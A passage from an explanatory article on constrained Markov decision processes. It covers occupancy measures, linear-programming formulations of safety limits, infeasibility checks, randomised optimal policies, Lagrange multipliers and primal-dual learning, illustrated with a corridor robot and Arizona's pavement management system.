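Dividing each entry in the fourth column by its state's total gives the stationary policy that achieves 1/2. At the entrance the robot goes forward with probability 0.05/0.1 = 1/2, and in the middle it goes forward with probability 0.045/0.045 = 1. The second probability is 1 because the robot reaches the middle only when the coin toss has selected going forward, so a second toss is unnecessary.

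If the robot goes forward with the same probability λ at both points, it reaches the end with probability λ². More generally, Müller and Montúfar prove that the occupancy measures of mixtures of two policies that differ in k states follow a curve given by ratios of polynomials of degree at most k, and that this curve is guaranteed to be a straight line only when k = 1.

The curvature can mislead a search over policies. Let p be the probability of going forward at the entrance and q the probability in the middle. Suppose that, after discounting, reaching the end is worth 1, stopping at the entrance 0.5 and stopping in the middle nothing. The expected score is

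pq + 0.5(1−p) = 0.5 + p(q − 0.5).

At p = q = 0 the score is 0.5, and no small change to p and q raises it. If q is below 0.5, raising p lowers the score. A method that makes only small improvements can therefore get stuck at "never forward", although "always forward" scores 1. In terms of x, the score is a weighted sum of frequencies, so every local maximum over the polytope is a global one, and the score rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 along the straight line between the two policies' occupancy measures.

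The policies (p,q) form a square, but the occupancy measures form a triangle, because all policies with p = 0 have the same occupancy measure. The search gets stuck on this edge of the square. Müller and Montúfar note that from any policy there is a path to an optimal one along which the reward never falls. Here the path first raises q to 1, which doesn't change the occupancy measure while p = 0, and then raises p.

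The advantage depends on treating the entries of x as the unknowns. Milosevic and Scherf point out that deep reinforcement learning instead adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and that the map from those parameters to x is highly non-convex, so these methods still look for local optima. The advantage also depends on the robot being able to tell the middle from the entrance. Otherwise, it must use the same λ at both points, and its achievable tables form a curve inside the triangle.

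### Runs of fixed length

When a run lasts exactly T steps, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so the method needs a separate table for each step, x_t(s,a) = Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a). Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give the corresponding equations. The first table must match the starting distribution, and each later one must match what arrives from the step before:

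Σ_a x_0(s,a) = μ0(s) and Σ_a x_{t+1}(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x_t(s′,a′).

There is no discount factor, and every table sums to 1. The recovered policy has a separate rule for each step, π_t(a|s) = x_t(s,a)/Σ_{a′} x_t(s,a′), with any action allowed where the denominator is zero. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses policies of this form to explore an unknown environment within a safety limit. Here too, a longer memory adds nothing, because randomized rules that depend only on the time and state can produce every achievable set of tables. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) restates this known result.

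The corners again come from deterministic policies, but several policies can produce the same corner. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) traces this to combinations of state and time that a policy never reaches. For example, the two-route robot has 2^4 = 16 deterministic policies over four steps. It is at the junction only at steps 0 and 2, so the actions a policy assigns there at steps 1 and 3 have no effect. The 16 policies therefore produce only four corners.

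The programs are also larger. With 100 states, four actions and 50 steps there are 20,000 unknowns, compared with 400 for the discounted version.

### Long-run averages

Some systems run indefinitely, and their owners care as much about next year as about today. The natural measure is then the plain share of time spent in each state and action. Setting γ = 1 removes the starting distribution from the flow equations and leaves

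Σ_a x(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

Adding these equations over all states now gives only X = X, so the condition that the entries sum to 1 has to be included separately.

The long-run share of time that a policy spends in a state may not exist. Suppose the robot can stay in its room or switch between rooms A and B at each step. If it spends 1 step in A, 10 in B, 100 in A and so on, the share of time spent in A keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* therefore defines a policy's occupancy as the set of all values that the running shares keep returning to.

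A policy with memory can also produce long-run frequencies that no stationary policy can. Suppose the robot starts in A and tosses a coin once to decide whether to stay in A forever or move to B and stay there. Its long-run frequencies are 1/2 for staying in A and 1/2 for staying in B. The formula for π turns these into "always stay", but a robot that follows this rule from A never reaches B. No other stationary policy produces these frequencies. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the single switch accounts for 0.05 of the total frequency, and the formula correctly gives a policy that leaves A with probability 1/11 at each step. As γ approaches 1, that probability shrinks to zero.

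*Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives a condition that rules this out. Under every stationary policy, the system must have only one group of states that it eventually enters and keeps revisiting, and it must reach that group in finite expected time. If a finite model meets this condition, stationary policies produce every achievable set of long-run frequencies, and the corners again come from deterministic policies. The two rooms fail the condition because each room is its own group under "always stay".

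Long-run frequencies depend only on how a policy behaves in the limit. Altman and Shwartz used this in adaptive control, where a controller can estimate unknown quantities as it runs and still achieve the best long-run average. The same property weakens a safety constraint on long-run average cost, since a million harmful steps at the start would add nothing to that average.

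## How does a safety limit turn the problem into a linear program?

The flow equations are linear and describe every table of visit frequencies that a policy can produce. Expected reward and expected costs are weighted sums of those frequencies, so a limit on an expected cost is a linear inequality. Finding the best policy within the safety limits therefore means maximising expected reward subject to linear equations and inequalities, which is a linear program.

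### The program, line by line

For an MDP with costs c_1, …, c_k and limits b_1, …, b_k, the program is

maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s,

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) c_i(s,a) ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, k,

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The frequencies x(s,a) are the only unknowns. The designer supplies all the other numbers, including the transition probabilities, so this version of the method works only when those probabilities are already known or estimated.

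The first line is the average reward, and the flow equations keep the solver to tables that some policy can produce.

Each safety limit adds one linear constraint to the program. A limit B_i on a total discounted cost becomes the bound b_i = (1−γ)B_i in that constraint. A lower limit, such as a minimum rate of deliveries, takes the same form once both sides are multiplied by −1.

The last line excludes negative frequencies. Without it, the solver could offset the harm on one route with a negative number of trips on another.

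Each safety limit makes a flat cut through the occupancy polytope. The costs c_i(s,a) are fixed, so the tables whose average cost is exactly b_i lie on a flat surface, and the limit keeps the part of the polytope on one side of it. The remaining region is still convex with flat faces, so the problem stays a linear program however many limits the designer adds.

The policies of the robot with three routes form a triangle with corners at always long, always medium and always short. A limit of b = 0.1 keeps the first corner and cuts off the other two, which have average costs of 0.142 and 0.474. The cut creates two new corners, on the edges leading away from always long. At one, the robot takes the medium road on about 70% of trips and the long road on the rest, for a reward of 0.740. At the other, it takes the short road on about 21% of trips and the long road on the rest, for a reward of 0.574.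 Always long has a reward of 0.474. A weighted sum has its maximum at a corner, so the mixture with the medium road is best because it has the highest reward of the three.

The online notes *Linear programming formulation* give this ease of adding constraints as a benefit of linear programming over value iteration and policy iteration, the usual ways of solving an MDP. Those methods find the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow. A limit on average cost is harder for them to handle, because it ties together choices in states that may be far apart. (The notes leave the factor 1−γ out of the flow equations, so the limit in their program applies to the total discounted cost.)

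### The robot with a limit of 0.1

Suppose the owner of the original two-route robot tolerates one corridor visit per run on average, so B = 1 and b = 0.1. The table below shows the whole program, with one column for each unknown. Each row lists the numbers that multiply the unknowns.

| Row | x(J,short) | x(J,long) | x(H) | x(L) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | maximise |
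| Flow at J | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | = 0.1 |
| Flow at H | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | = 0 |
| Flow at L | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | = 0 |
| Corridor limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ≤ 0.1 |

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Whatever the robot chooses, x(J) = 0.526, which leaves x(H) + x(L) = 0.474.

The reward is therefore

2x(H) + x(L) = x(H) + 0.474,

which is largest when x(H) is as large as the limit allows. The rest follows:

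- x(H) = 0.100
- x(J,short) = 0.100/0.9 = 0.111
- x(J,long) = 0.526 − 0.111 = 0.415
- x(L) = 0.9 × 0.415 = 0.374

The average reward is 0.574. Dividing x(J,short) by x(J) turns the table back into a policy, with p = 0.111/0.526 = 0.211. The robot takes the short route on about 21% of its trips.

| Policy | Average cost | Average reward | Within b = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 0.474 | Yes |
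| Short on 21% of trips | 0.100 | 0.574 | Yes |
| Always short | 0.474 | 0.947 | No |

The always-long policy is safe but uses none of the allowance, while the always-short policy earns the most reward but exceeds the limit almost fivefold. The solution randomises between long and short, and the next section explains why.

### Size and solving time

With n states, m actions in each state and k limits, the program has nm unknowns, n flow equations and k safety rows. An extra limit adds only one row, however many states there are, but an extra state variable multiplies the number of states, and with it the number of unknowns and flow equations. For example, a warehouse robot on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, with ten battery levels and five actions, has 100,000 states and 500,000 unknowns. If the state must also include which cell one moving person occupies, the number of unknowns rises to 5 billion.

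General-purpose solvers struggle long before that point. The simplex method moves between corners of the feasible region and interior-point methods move through its interior, but both repeatedly solve systems of about n + k linear equations. If most of the entries in these systems are non-zero, the work of solving one directly grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by about eight. Storage is also a problem, because with 5,000 states, ten actions and half of all transitions possible, the model alone contains 125 million transition probabilities.

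Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoided putting everything into one large program. Their method handles the flow equations and the safety limits separately. It keeps a working table w and repeats three steps:

1. Find the occupancy measure d that best balances high reward against closeness to w, ignoring the safety limits.
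2. Find the table z that satisfies the safety limits and is closest to 2d − w, ignoring the flow equations.
3. Add z − d to w.

If some policy satisfies the limits, d and z converge to the same table, which solves the original program. The first step resembles ordinary planning without limits. Its main calculation uses the same matrix every time, so the computer can do the slow part once, at the start. When there are only a few linear limits, the second step reduces to a small problem with one unknown per limit.

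Grontas and colleagues timed their method against Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. They used random MDPs with ten actions and ten linear limits. In the sparse problems each action could lead to 5% of the states, and in the dense ones to 50%. Gurobi ran an interior-point method and two versions of simplex in parallel, and stopped when the first one finished. They averaged the times over ten runs.

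| States | Unknowns | Splitting, sparse | Gurobi, sparse | Splitting, dense | Gurobi, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.48 s | 0.05 s | 0.39 s | 0.07 s |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 s | 1.80 s | 0.63 s | 2.96 s |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 11.52 s | 20.13 s | 4.98 s | 118.15 s |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 11.89 s | 71.98 s | 10.58 s | 756.65 s |

From 1,000 to 5,000 states, Gurobi's time on the dense problems grew about 256-fold, while the splitting method's time grew about 17-fold. Gurobi was faster than the splitting method at 100 states. A third method, which repeatedly solves an ordinary MDP with penalties for cost and adjusts the penalties, took 86 to 89 seconds on the largest problems.

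The splitting method trades some accuracy for speed. Its solutions were typically 1–5% worse than Gurobi's on the quantity being optimised, which may be acceptable when the alternative is no solution. Grontas and colleagues also tried a curved constraint that kept the occupancy measure within a fixed distance of a given one. Gurobi ran out of memory on the dense problems with 3,000 and 5,000 states, while the splitting method solved them in about 3 and 10 seconds.

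In the experiments by Grontas and colleagues, Gurobi solved problems with 1,000 states in three seconds or less, which does not support their claim that linear programming is computationally challenging even for small state and action spaces. For a model of that size, a standard solver is adequate and more accurate. The absolute times date from 2024, so their growth with the number of states is the more lasting result. Even 5,000 states is tiny compared with the number needed for the warehouse robot that has to keep track of one person, and a model that large needs the approximations described in a later section.

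### When no policy meets the limits

A solver may report that the program is infeasible, meaning that no table satisfies all the constraints. Every policy has an occupancy measure, so the flow equations always have a non-negative solution, and the conflict must involve at least one safety limit. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the limits, but a designer can check this with the solver.

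With a single limit, changing the objective to minimise Σ x(s,a)c(s,a), subject to the flow equations and x ≥ 0, gives the smallest achievable cost. If this cost exceeds the limit, no policy can satisfy the limit. For the two-route robot the smallest cost is 0, because the robot can always take the safe road. If loose stones on that road gave each step there a cost of 0.25, the smallest achievable cost would be 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118, and no policy could satisfy a limit of 0.1. The owner would have to clear the stones, accept a higher limit or not use the robot.

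This check helps in choosing b even when the program is feasible. In the original example, no policy can meet a limit below 0. A limit above 0.474, such as b = 0.5, does not constrain the robot because even always choosing short satisfies it.

Several limits can be impossible to satisfy together even if each can be satisfied alone. Suppose the safe road is popular with walkers, so the owner adds a second limit, x(L) ≤ 0.3, to the corridor limit x(H) ≤ 0.1. The robot can reduce either frequency to zero by always taking the other route. But it must take one of the two on every trip, and the flow equations give x(H) + x(L) = 0.474, which exceeds the total of 0.4 that the two limits allow.

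Adding the two limits therefore proves that the program is infeasible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible linear program has a proof of this kind, in which some weighted combination of the constraints gives a contradiction. Many solvers can report the weights. Constraints with zero weight play no part in that contradiction, so the designer can look for the conflict among the others.

We can find the smallest increase that makes the limits compatible by adding one more unknown, z ≥ 0, replacing each limit b_i with b_i + z, and minimising z. This is another linear program, and it always has a solution because a large enough z makes every policy acceptable. If the minimum is z = 0, the original limits are compatible. For the robot, the minimum is z = 0.037, which raises the limits to 0.137 in the corridor and 0.337 on the road.

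The owner rarely wants to relax every limit equally. If the corridor limit protects workers and the road limit only avoids annoying walkers, the corridor limit should stay at 0.1. Minimising x(L) with that limit in place gives 0.374, so only the road limit is relaxed. When the limits have different units, such as collisions and kilowatt-hours, adding the same z to each makes even less sense, and each limit needs its own multiple of z.

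The splitting method produces a similar answer as a by-product. If no policy satisfies the limits, the method's working table w never converges, but the change in w at each step approaches a fixed table. Grontas and colleagues show that this fixed table gives the smallest shift of the constraints that makes the problem feasible, measured by straight-line distance. With linear limits, the method also converges to the best policy for the shifted problem. In the walkers example, the shift is again 0.037 for each limit.

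An experiment tested this approach on a simulated grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles and γ = 0.99. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, with a 5% chance at each step of ending up in a random neighbouring cell. One limit applied to the discounted share of time spent in obstacle cells, and the other to the discounted share spent outside the destination. Even when it ignored the obstacles, the agent could not get the second share below 0.396. A 50-step trip gives about that value if the agent then stays at the destination, and the shortest route takes 48 steps.

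With a travel limit of 0.9, obstacle limits of 0.001 and 0.0002 (an expected 0.1 and 0.02 discounted obstacle visits per run) were both feasible, and the stricter one led to a longer route. At 0.00002 the problem became infeasible, and the method returned a policy that steered away from the obstacles and headed for the destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When Grontas and colleagues tightened the travel limit to 0.6 as well, the policy seemed to choose at random between wandering in a safe part of the grid and taking a route to the destination that was not safe enough.

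The second policy is a poor choice to deploy if the obstacles are people. It is the closest compromise by distance, but that distance doesn't reflect which limit matters more. The policy is useful for showing the designer that the two requirements conflict. Someone then has to decide which to relax, and if the safety limit must hold, it should be the task requirement.

A very strict limit can also be smaller than the solver's margin of error. In their standard settings, Grontas and colleagues accepted a violation of up to 0.0001 × (1 + |b|). With an obstacle limit of 0.00002, the solver could accept a policy with about six times the permitted cost. They used smaller tolerances for the numerically difficult cases. Any solver's answer can be checked with little computation by converting it into a policy, solving the flow equations for that policy alone and comparing its exact cost with the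 limit.

### Arizona's highways

Road maintenance was an early use of such a program. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983), Arizona decided in the mid-1970s to develop mathematical models for its pavements and hired a consultant. The models were largely complete by 1979, and the state first applied the optimisation model in 1980. The consultant, Woodward-Clyde, described the optimisation model in a two-volume report, *Development of a Network Optimization System* (Kulkarni, Golabi and colleagues, 1980).

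Wang and Zaniewski (1996) revisited the system in *20/30 Hindsight*. The system used a Markov process to represent how traffic and weather wore down the pavement and how much the pavement improved at different levels of funding. It then used a linear program to minimise the agency's total cost of keeping the state's whole pavement network at specified standards. Cost takes the place of reward here, with the sign reversed, and the standards for road condition take the place of safety limits.

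In a model of this kind, x(s,a) can stand for the share of road miles in condition s that receive treatment a in a given year. A rule that at most 5% of miles may be in poor condition is then

Σ_a x(poor,a) ≤ 0.05,

and a rule that at least 80% must be good is a floor on the corresponding sum. The flow equations require the miles in each condition next year to match what this year's conditions and treatments produce.

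An example with invented figures shows how the standards affect the budget. Suppose a good mile has a 10% chance of becoming poor each year if the agency leaves it alone. Resurfacing it costs $10,000 and keeps it good for the year. Rebuilding a poor mile costs $50,000 and makes it good again. If the shares must stay constant from year to year, these are the cheapest plans under two standards.

| | At most 10% poor | At most 5% poor |
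|---|---|---|
| Good, left alone | 90% | 50% |
| Good, resurfaced | 0% | 45% |
| Poor, rebuilt | 9% | 5% |
| Poor, left alone | 1% | 0% |
| Yearly cost per mile | $4,500 | $7,000 |

Without a standard, the cheapest plan is to spend nothing and let every road become poor. Under the looser standard, the agency waits for roads to fail and rebuilds most of them, while the stricter one requires it to resurface nearly half the network before those roads fail.

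The shares in this example are undiscounted, which suits a standard that must hold every year. With discounting, an agency could satisfy the same limit by keeping roads in excellent condition now and letting them decline later. A real network also doesn't start with the right shares, so an agency needs a plan for the years before it reaches them. It can get one from the program for runs of fixed length, which has a separate table of frequencies for each year.

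Arkansas used a simpler approach at the time, according to the Federal Highway Administration's review of eight states. It scored asphalt roads by taking the square root of the product of a ride rating and a damage rating, adjusted the result for traffic, and ranked its projects accordingly. Such a ranking identifies the worst roads, but it cannot show that resurfacing good roads early would be a cheaper way to meet a standard, because it does not model how roads deteriorate.

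Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) reported in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* that Arizona's system covered 7,400 miles of highway and saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. They forecast savings of $101 million over the following four years. The abstract doesn't specify the spending plan used for comparison. A saving against an earlier budget request would be weaker evidence than a saving against the cheapest plan an experienced engineer could have drawn up for the same road conditions. The evaluation also wasn't independent, since Golabi and Kulkarni had worked on the consultants' report and Way worked for the transportation department.

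The system won a management science award in 1982. By 2020, the Arizona Department of Transportation had moved to a commercial web-based application to manage its pavements.

A network-wide program also determines only what share of poor miles to rebuild, not which ones. If the agency only has to stay within a budget, the choice among roads in the same condition may not matter much. It does matter when roadworks disrupt traffic, because closing two parallel routes at once is worse than closing two distant ones. Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, found that MDP-based methods are optimal for allocating budgets but become internally inconsistent once constraints of this kind are added. An MDP state that recorded the condition of every road separately could express such constraints, but with only two conditions and 50 roads it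 would have 2^50 possible values, or about a million billion.

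## Why does the best safe policy often choose at random, and what do the multipliers mean?

An MDP without limits always has an optimal policy that never randomises. A safety limit can rule that policy out and make a random one the best allowed, which is why the robot takes the short route on 21% of its trips. With k limits, some optimal policy uses at most k actions beyond one per state, so it randomises in at most k states. Solving the linear program also yields a multiplier for each limit, which measures how fast the best achievable reward would rise if that limit were loosened slightly.

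### Counting the random choices

Each limit gets a slack variable z_i ≥ 0 for the unused part of the allowance, so that Σ x(s,a)c_i(s,a) + z_i = b_i. The program now has n flow equations and k limit equations in non-negative unknowns.

A corner has at most n + k positive unknowns. If a solution has more, its positive unknowns outnumber the equations, so we can change some of them together without violating any equation. A small enough change in either direction keeps them positive. The solution therefore lies strictly between two others and is not a corner.

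Every state that the policy visits has at least one action with a positive entry. If the policy visits all n states, at most k positive entries remain for extra actions. A state that the policy never visits has no positive entries, and its flow equation reduces to 0 = 0, so neither the state nor its equation counts. A feasible program has an optimal corner, so some optimal policy has at most k extra actions in total.

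The robot has three states and one limit, so the solution can have up to four positive unknowns. With b = 0.1, these are x(J,short), x(J,long), x(H) and x(L), and the slack is zero. With b = 0.5, the slack is positive instead of x(J,long), so the robot always picks short.

For a warehouse robot with 100,000 states and two safety constraints, at least one optimal policy is deterministic in at least 99,998 states. It may choose at random between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. A simplex solver returns such a policy, but when several policies are equally good, an interior-point solver can return one that randomises more.

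With a single limit b, then, an extra action appears at a corner only if the policy's cost equals b. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every reward-maximising policy exceeds the limit, every optimal safe policy has a cost of exactly b. If one had a lower cost, we could mix its occupancy measure with a little of a reward-maximising policy's measure. The mixture would earn more and still satisfy the limit, so the original policy could not have been optimal. The best safe policy therefore has no margin for error, and a designer who wants a margin must choose a smaller b.

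### One coin toss or many

The robot can also randomise once, before it starts. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions and for non-negative costs, a mixture of at most k + 1 deterministic stationary policies is enough to solve a problem with k limits. Their result covers models with general state and action spaces where the process can end in an absorbing state. The robot's mixture is "always short" with probability 0.211 and "always long" otherwise.

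Tossing once and tossing on every trip give the same occupancy measure, but they distribute the harm differently. With a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Toss on every trip | Toss once per run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that enter the corridor | 53% | 19% |
| Average passages in those runs | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Average passages over all runs | 1 | 1 |

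If workers can tolerate an occasional passage but not five in a row, the owner should prefer the first method, even though both methods count the same under the limit.

An owner may object to any coin toss that decides whether people face a hazard, but a policy that avoids chance can earn less. Among deterministic stationary policies, only "always long" satisfies b = 0.1, and its reward of 0.474 is 17% below the optimum. The loss depends on how close a deterministic policy comes to the limit. With the medium road and b = 0.2, "always medium" earns 0.853, less than 2% below the optimum of 0.869. With the same road but b = 0.1, the loss is 36%. Requiring one action per state also makes the search harder, because it adds yes-or-no variables and the problem is no longer a linear program.

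The robot can keep about 91% of the gain from randomising by following a timetable in which it takes the short route on its third trip and on every fifth trip after that. Its average cost is then 0.091 and its reward is 0.564, and workers know when to expect it. However, the robot has to count its trips, which makes the model five times larger.

Policies don't need to choose at random in atomless models, where no single starting state or next state has positive probability. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) gives two new proofs that deterministic stationary policies in these models can achieve every combination of expected reward and costs that any policy can. Its version of the theorem covers more general state spaces than the original.

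Variation in the state can replace the coin flip. A robot that stops at a slightly different point each time could take the short route whenever it stops within a range that it lands in 21% of the time. An onlooker would find this robot just as hard to predict as one that flips a coin. The theorem also does not apply to finite models, because their states have positive probabilities.

### The dual program

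Every linear program has a companion, its dual, which looks for the lowest upper bound on the original objective. To derive it, attach a number V(s) to each flow equation and a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 to each limit, and add them to the reward:

L = Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) + Σ_s V(s)[(1−γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′)x(s′,a′) − Σ_a x(s,a)] + Σ_i λ_i[b_i − Σ x(s,a)c_i(s,a)].

This expression is the Lagrangian. If x satisfies all the constraints, the terms with V are zero and the terms with λ are not negative, so L is at least the reward. Collecting everything that multiplies x(s,a) gives

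L = (1−γ) Σ_s μ0(s)V(s) + Σ_i λ_i b_i + Σ_{s,a} x(s,a)[r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s)].

If none of the last square brackets is positive, the first two terms are an upper bound on the reward of every safe policy. The dual program finds the lowest such bound:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s μ0(s)V(s) + Σ_i λ_i b_i

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′) for every s and a, and λ_i ≥ 0.

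In the solution, V(s) is the highest expected discounted total of reward minus weighted cost that any policy can obtain starting from s, at least in every state that affects the bound. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses the same kind of Lagrangian, with multipliers for both the flow equations and the limits.

For the robot, λ = 1 reduces the reward of 2 in the corridor to 1, the same as on the safe road. So V(H) = V(L) = 1 + 0.9V(J), and V(J) = 0.9V(H). Solving these equations gives V(J) = 0.9/0.19 = 4.737, and the bound is

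0.1 × 4.737 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.574.

The primal program, the original one in x, gave the same value. The bound is smallest at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the robot's best response is always short, and the bound is 0.947 − 0.374λ, which falls as λ rises. When λ is above 1, the best response is always long, and the bound is 0.474 + 0.1λ, which rises with λ.

For a finite model, the two programs have the same value if some policy satisfies the limits. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) showed that this equality extends to models with countably many states under suitable conditions.

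Because the two values are equal, every term x(s,a)[…] and every product λ_i z_i must be zero at the optimum. The zero terms mean that the policy can randomise only among actions with equal penalised values, such as short and long at λ = 1. The zero products mean that any limit with unused allowance has a multiplier of zero.

### What a multiplier measures

The multiplier λ is the reward gained per unit increase in the limit. Raising the robot's limit from 0.1 to 0.11 raises its average reward from 0.574 to 0.584. The multiplier is the same for discounted totals, because switching from averages to totals multiplies both the limit and the reward by 1/(1−γ).

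The rate holds only until a different pair of policies becomes the best mixture. With the medium road added, the multiplier changes as follows.

| Limit b | Multiplier | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.142 | 2.67 | Mix long and medium |
| 0.142 to 0.474 | 0.29 | Mix medium and short |
| Above 0.474 | 0 | Always short |

When b is exactly 0.142, the robot always takes the medium road, and any multiplier between 0.29 and 2.67 solves the dual problem. Relaxing the limit from there increases reward by 0.29 per unit of b, while tightening it reduces reward by 2.67 per unit.

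The invented highway budget from the previous section gives multipliers in dollars. Under the standard of at most 5% poor roads, allowing one more percentage point would save $600 per mile each year. Under the 10% standard, it would save only $50. The savings between the two standards average $500 per point, but nearly all of them come from loosening the limit from 5% to 9.1%.

If the corridor endangers workers, λ = 1 means that the owner's limit reduces reward by one unit for each unit of corridor time it avoids. The multiplier does not estimate how bad the harm is, so whether the exchange is worthwhile is a separate judgement. Any errors in the rewards and transition probabilities also carry over to the multiplier.

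### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Problems too large for a table of frequencies usually have to be solved in terms of policies, and reward is not a concave function of the policy. A non-concave problem can have a duality gap, where even the lowest dual bound is above the best reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained MDPs have no such gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

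The proof again uses mixtures. Suppose we have the best policies for two different sets of limits. The average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a policy that satisfies the average of the limits and earns the average of the rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, and together with Slater's condition this makes the duality gap zero.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result approximately to neural networks that can imitate any policy closely. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the policy's by at most ε in total, their occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that bound is 0.1, which allows the average of a cost between 0 and 1 to change by up to 0.05. This is half the robot's limit, so even a small approximation error can matter for safety.

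A duality gap can also appear when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, where a transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. The gap disappears when the bounds are equal.

Even without a gap, finding λ does not necessarily give you the policy. In the earlier comparison of limits and penalties, the robot's policies all tied at λ = 1, and no fixed penalty made the safe mixture the only optimum. This always happens when the best safe policy has to randomise, because an ordinary MDP with penalised rewards has at least one deterministic optimum. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call trying to solve a constrained problem with one fixed combined reward the "scalarization fallacy".

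Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a central one. From the centre it must move to an outer region, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. If it chooses between its two available actions with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each region, which is optimal. The multipliers for the two outer-region requirements are both 1, and at those values every policy scores the same. With the other multipliers they consider, the agent either stays in one outer region or returns to the centre as often as possible, and neither behaviour meets both requirements.

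In a small model, the limit itself resolves the tie. For the robot, only p = 0.211 uses exactly the whole allowance.

### Primal-dual learning and its oscillations

Primal-dual methods search for the policy and the multipliers together. Liu (2023), in *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describes a version that repeats three steps, written here for a cost:

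1. Find the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost.
2. Estimate that policy's cost.
3. Add η(cost − b) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace λ with 0 if it becomes negative.

The penalty therefore rises after a violation and falls otherwise, as in SFT-CoP. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, the robot goes through these rounds.

| Round | λ at the start | Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
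| 1–3 | 0, 0.374, 0.747 | Always short | 0.474 |
| 4–5 | 1.121, 1.021 | Always long | 0 |
| 6 | 0.921 | Always short | 0.474 |
| 7–9 | 1.295, 1.195, 1.095 | Always long | 0 |
| 10 | 0.995 | Always short | 0.474 |

Because the policy never settles, stopping after round 9 gives a robot that avoids the corridor, while stopping one round later gives one with almost five times the permitted cost. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes.

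Over many rounds, the method finds the right proportions. As long as λ never has to be reset to 0, it equals η times the total excess cost so far. In this example λ stays below 1.374, so after 1,000 rounds the average cost is at most 0.1014. The share of rounds with "always short" approaches 21%.

Learning systems usually replace the first step with a small improvement to the current policy, but the problem remains. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. In a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The learning curve looked stable when they averaged it over several runs, so a published average can hide the oscillation.

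Small policy updates can also delay the policy's response to a multiplier. In a simulation of the three-region example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that a multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 ten-step rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Obtaining a policy to deploy

One remedy is to average over training. Liu's algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the stored policies at random. To reach an error of ε, it needs a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε². Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and that the chosen policy may violate the limit badly even though the mixture satisfies it in expectation.

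The second objection is serious for the robot, since about one draw in five would send it through the corridor on every trip. In a small model, averaging the occupancy measures and converting the result back into a policy avoids this problem by giving one stationary policy with p close to 0.211. Large neural networks have no table of occupancy measures to average, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging the networks' parameters does not work.

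ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, changes the updates so that the last policy converges. It replaces the current gradient, the direction in which a small change improves an objective fastest, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This damps the circular motion between policy and multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues show that changing only the policy update or only the multiplier update is not enough in general. Their convergence proof treats the occupancy measure as the variable being optimized, so it does not directly cover a neural network's parameters.

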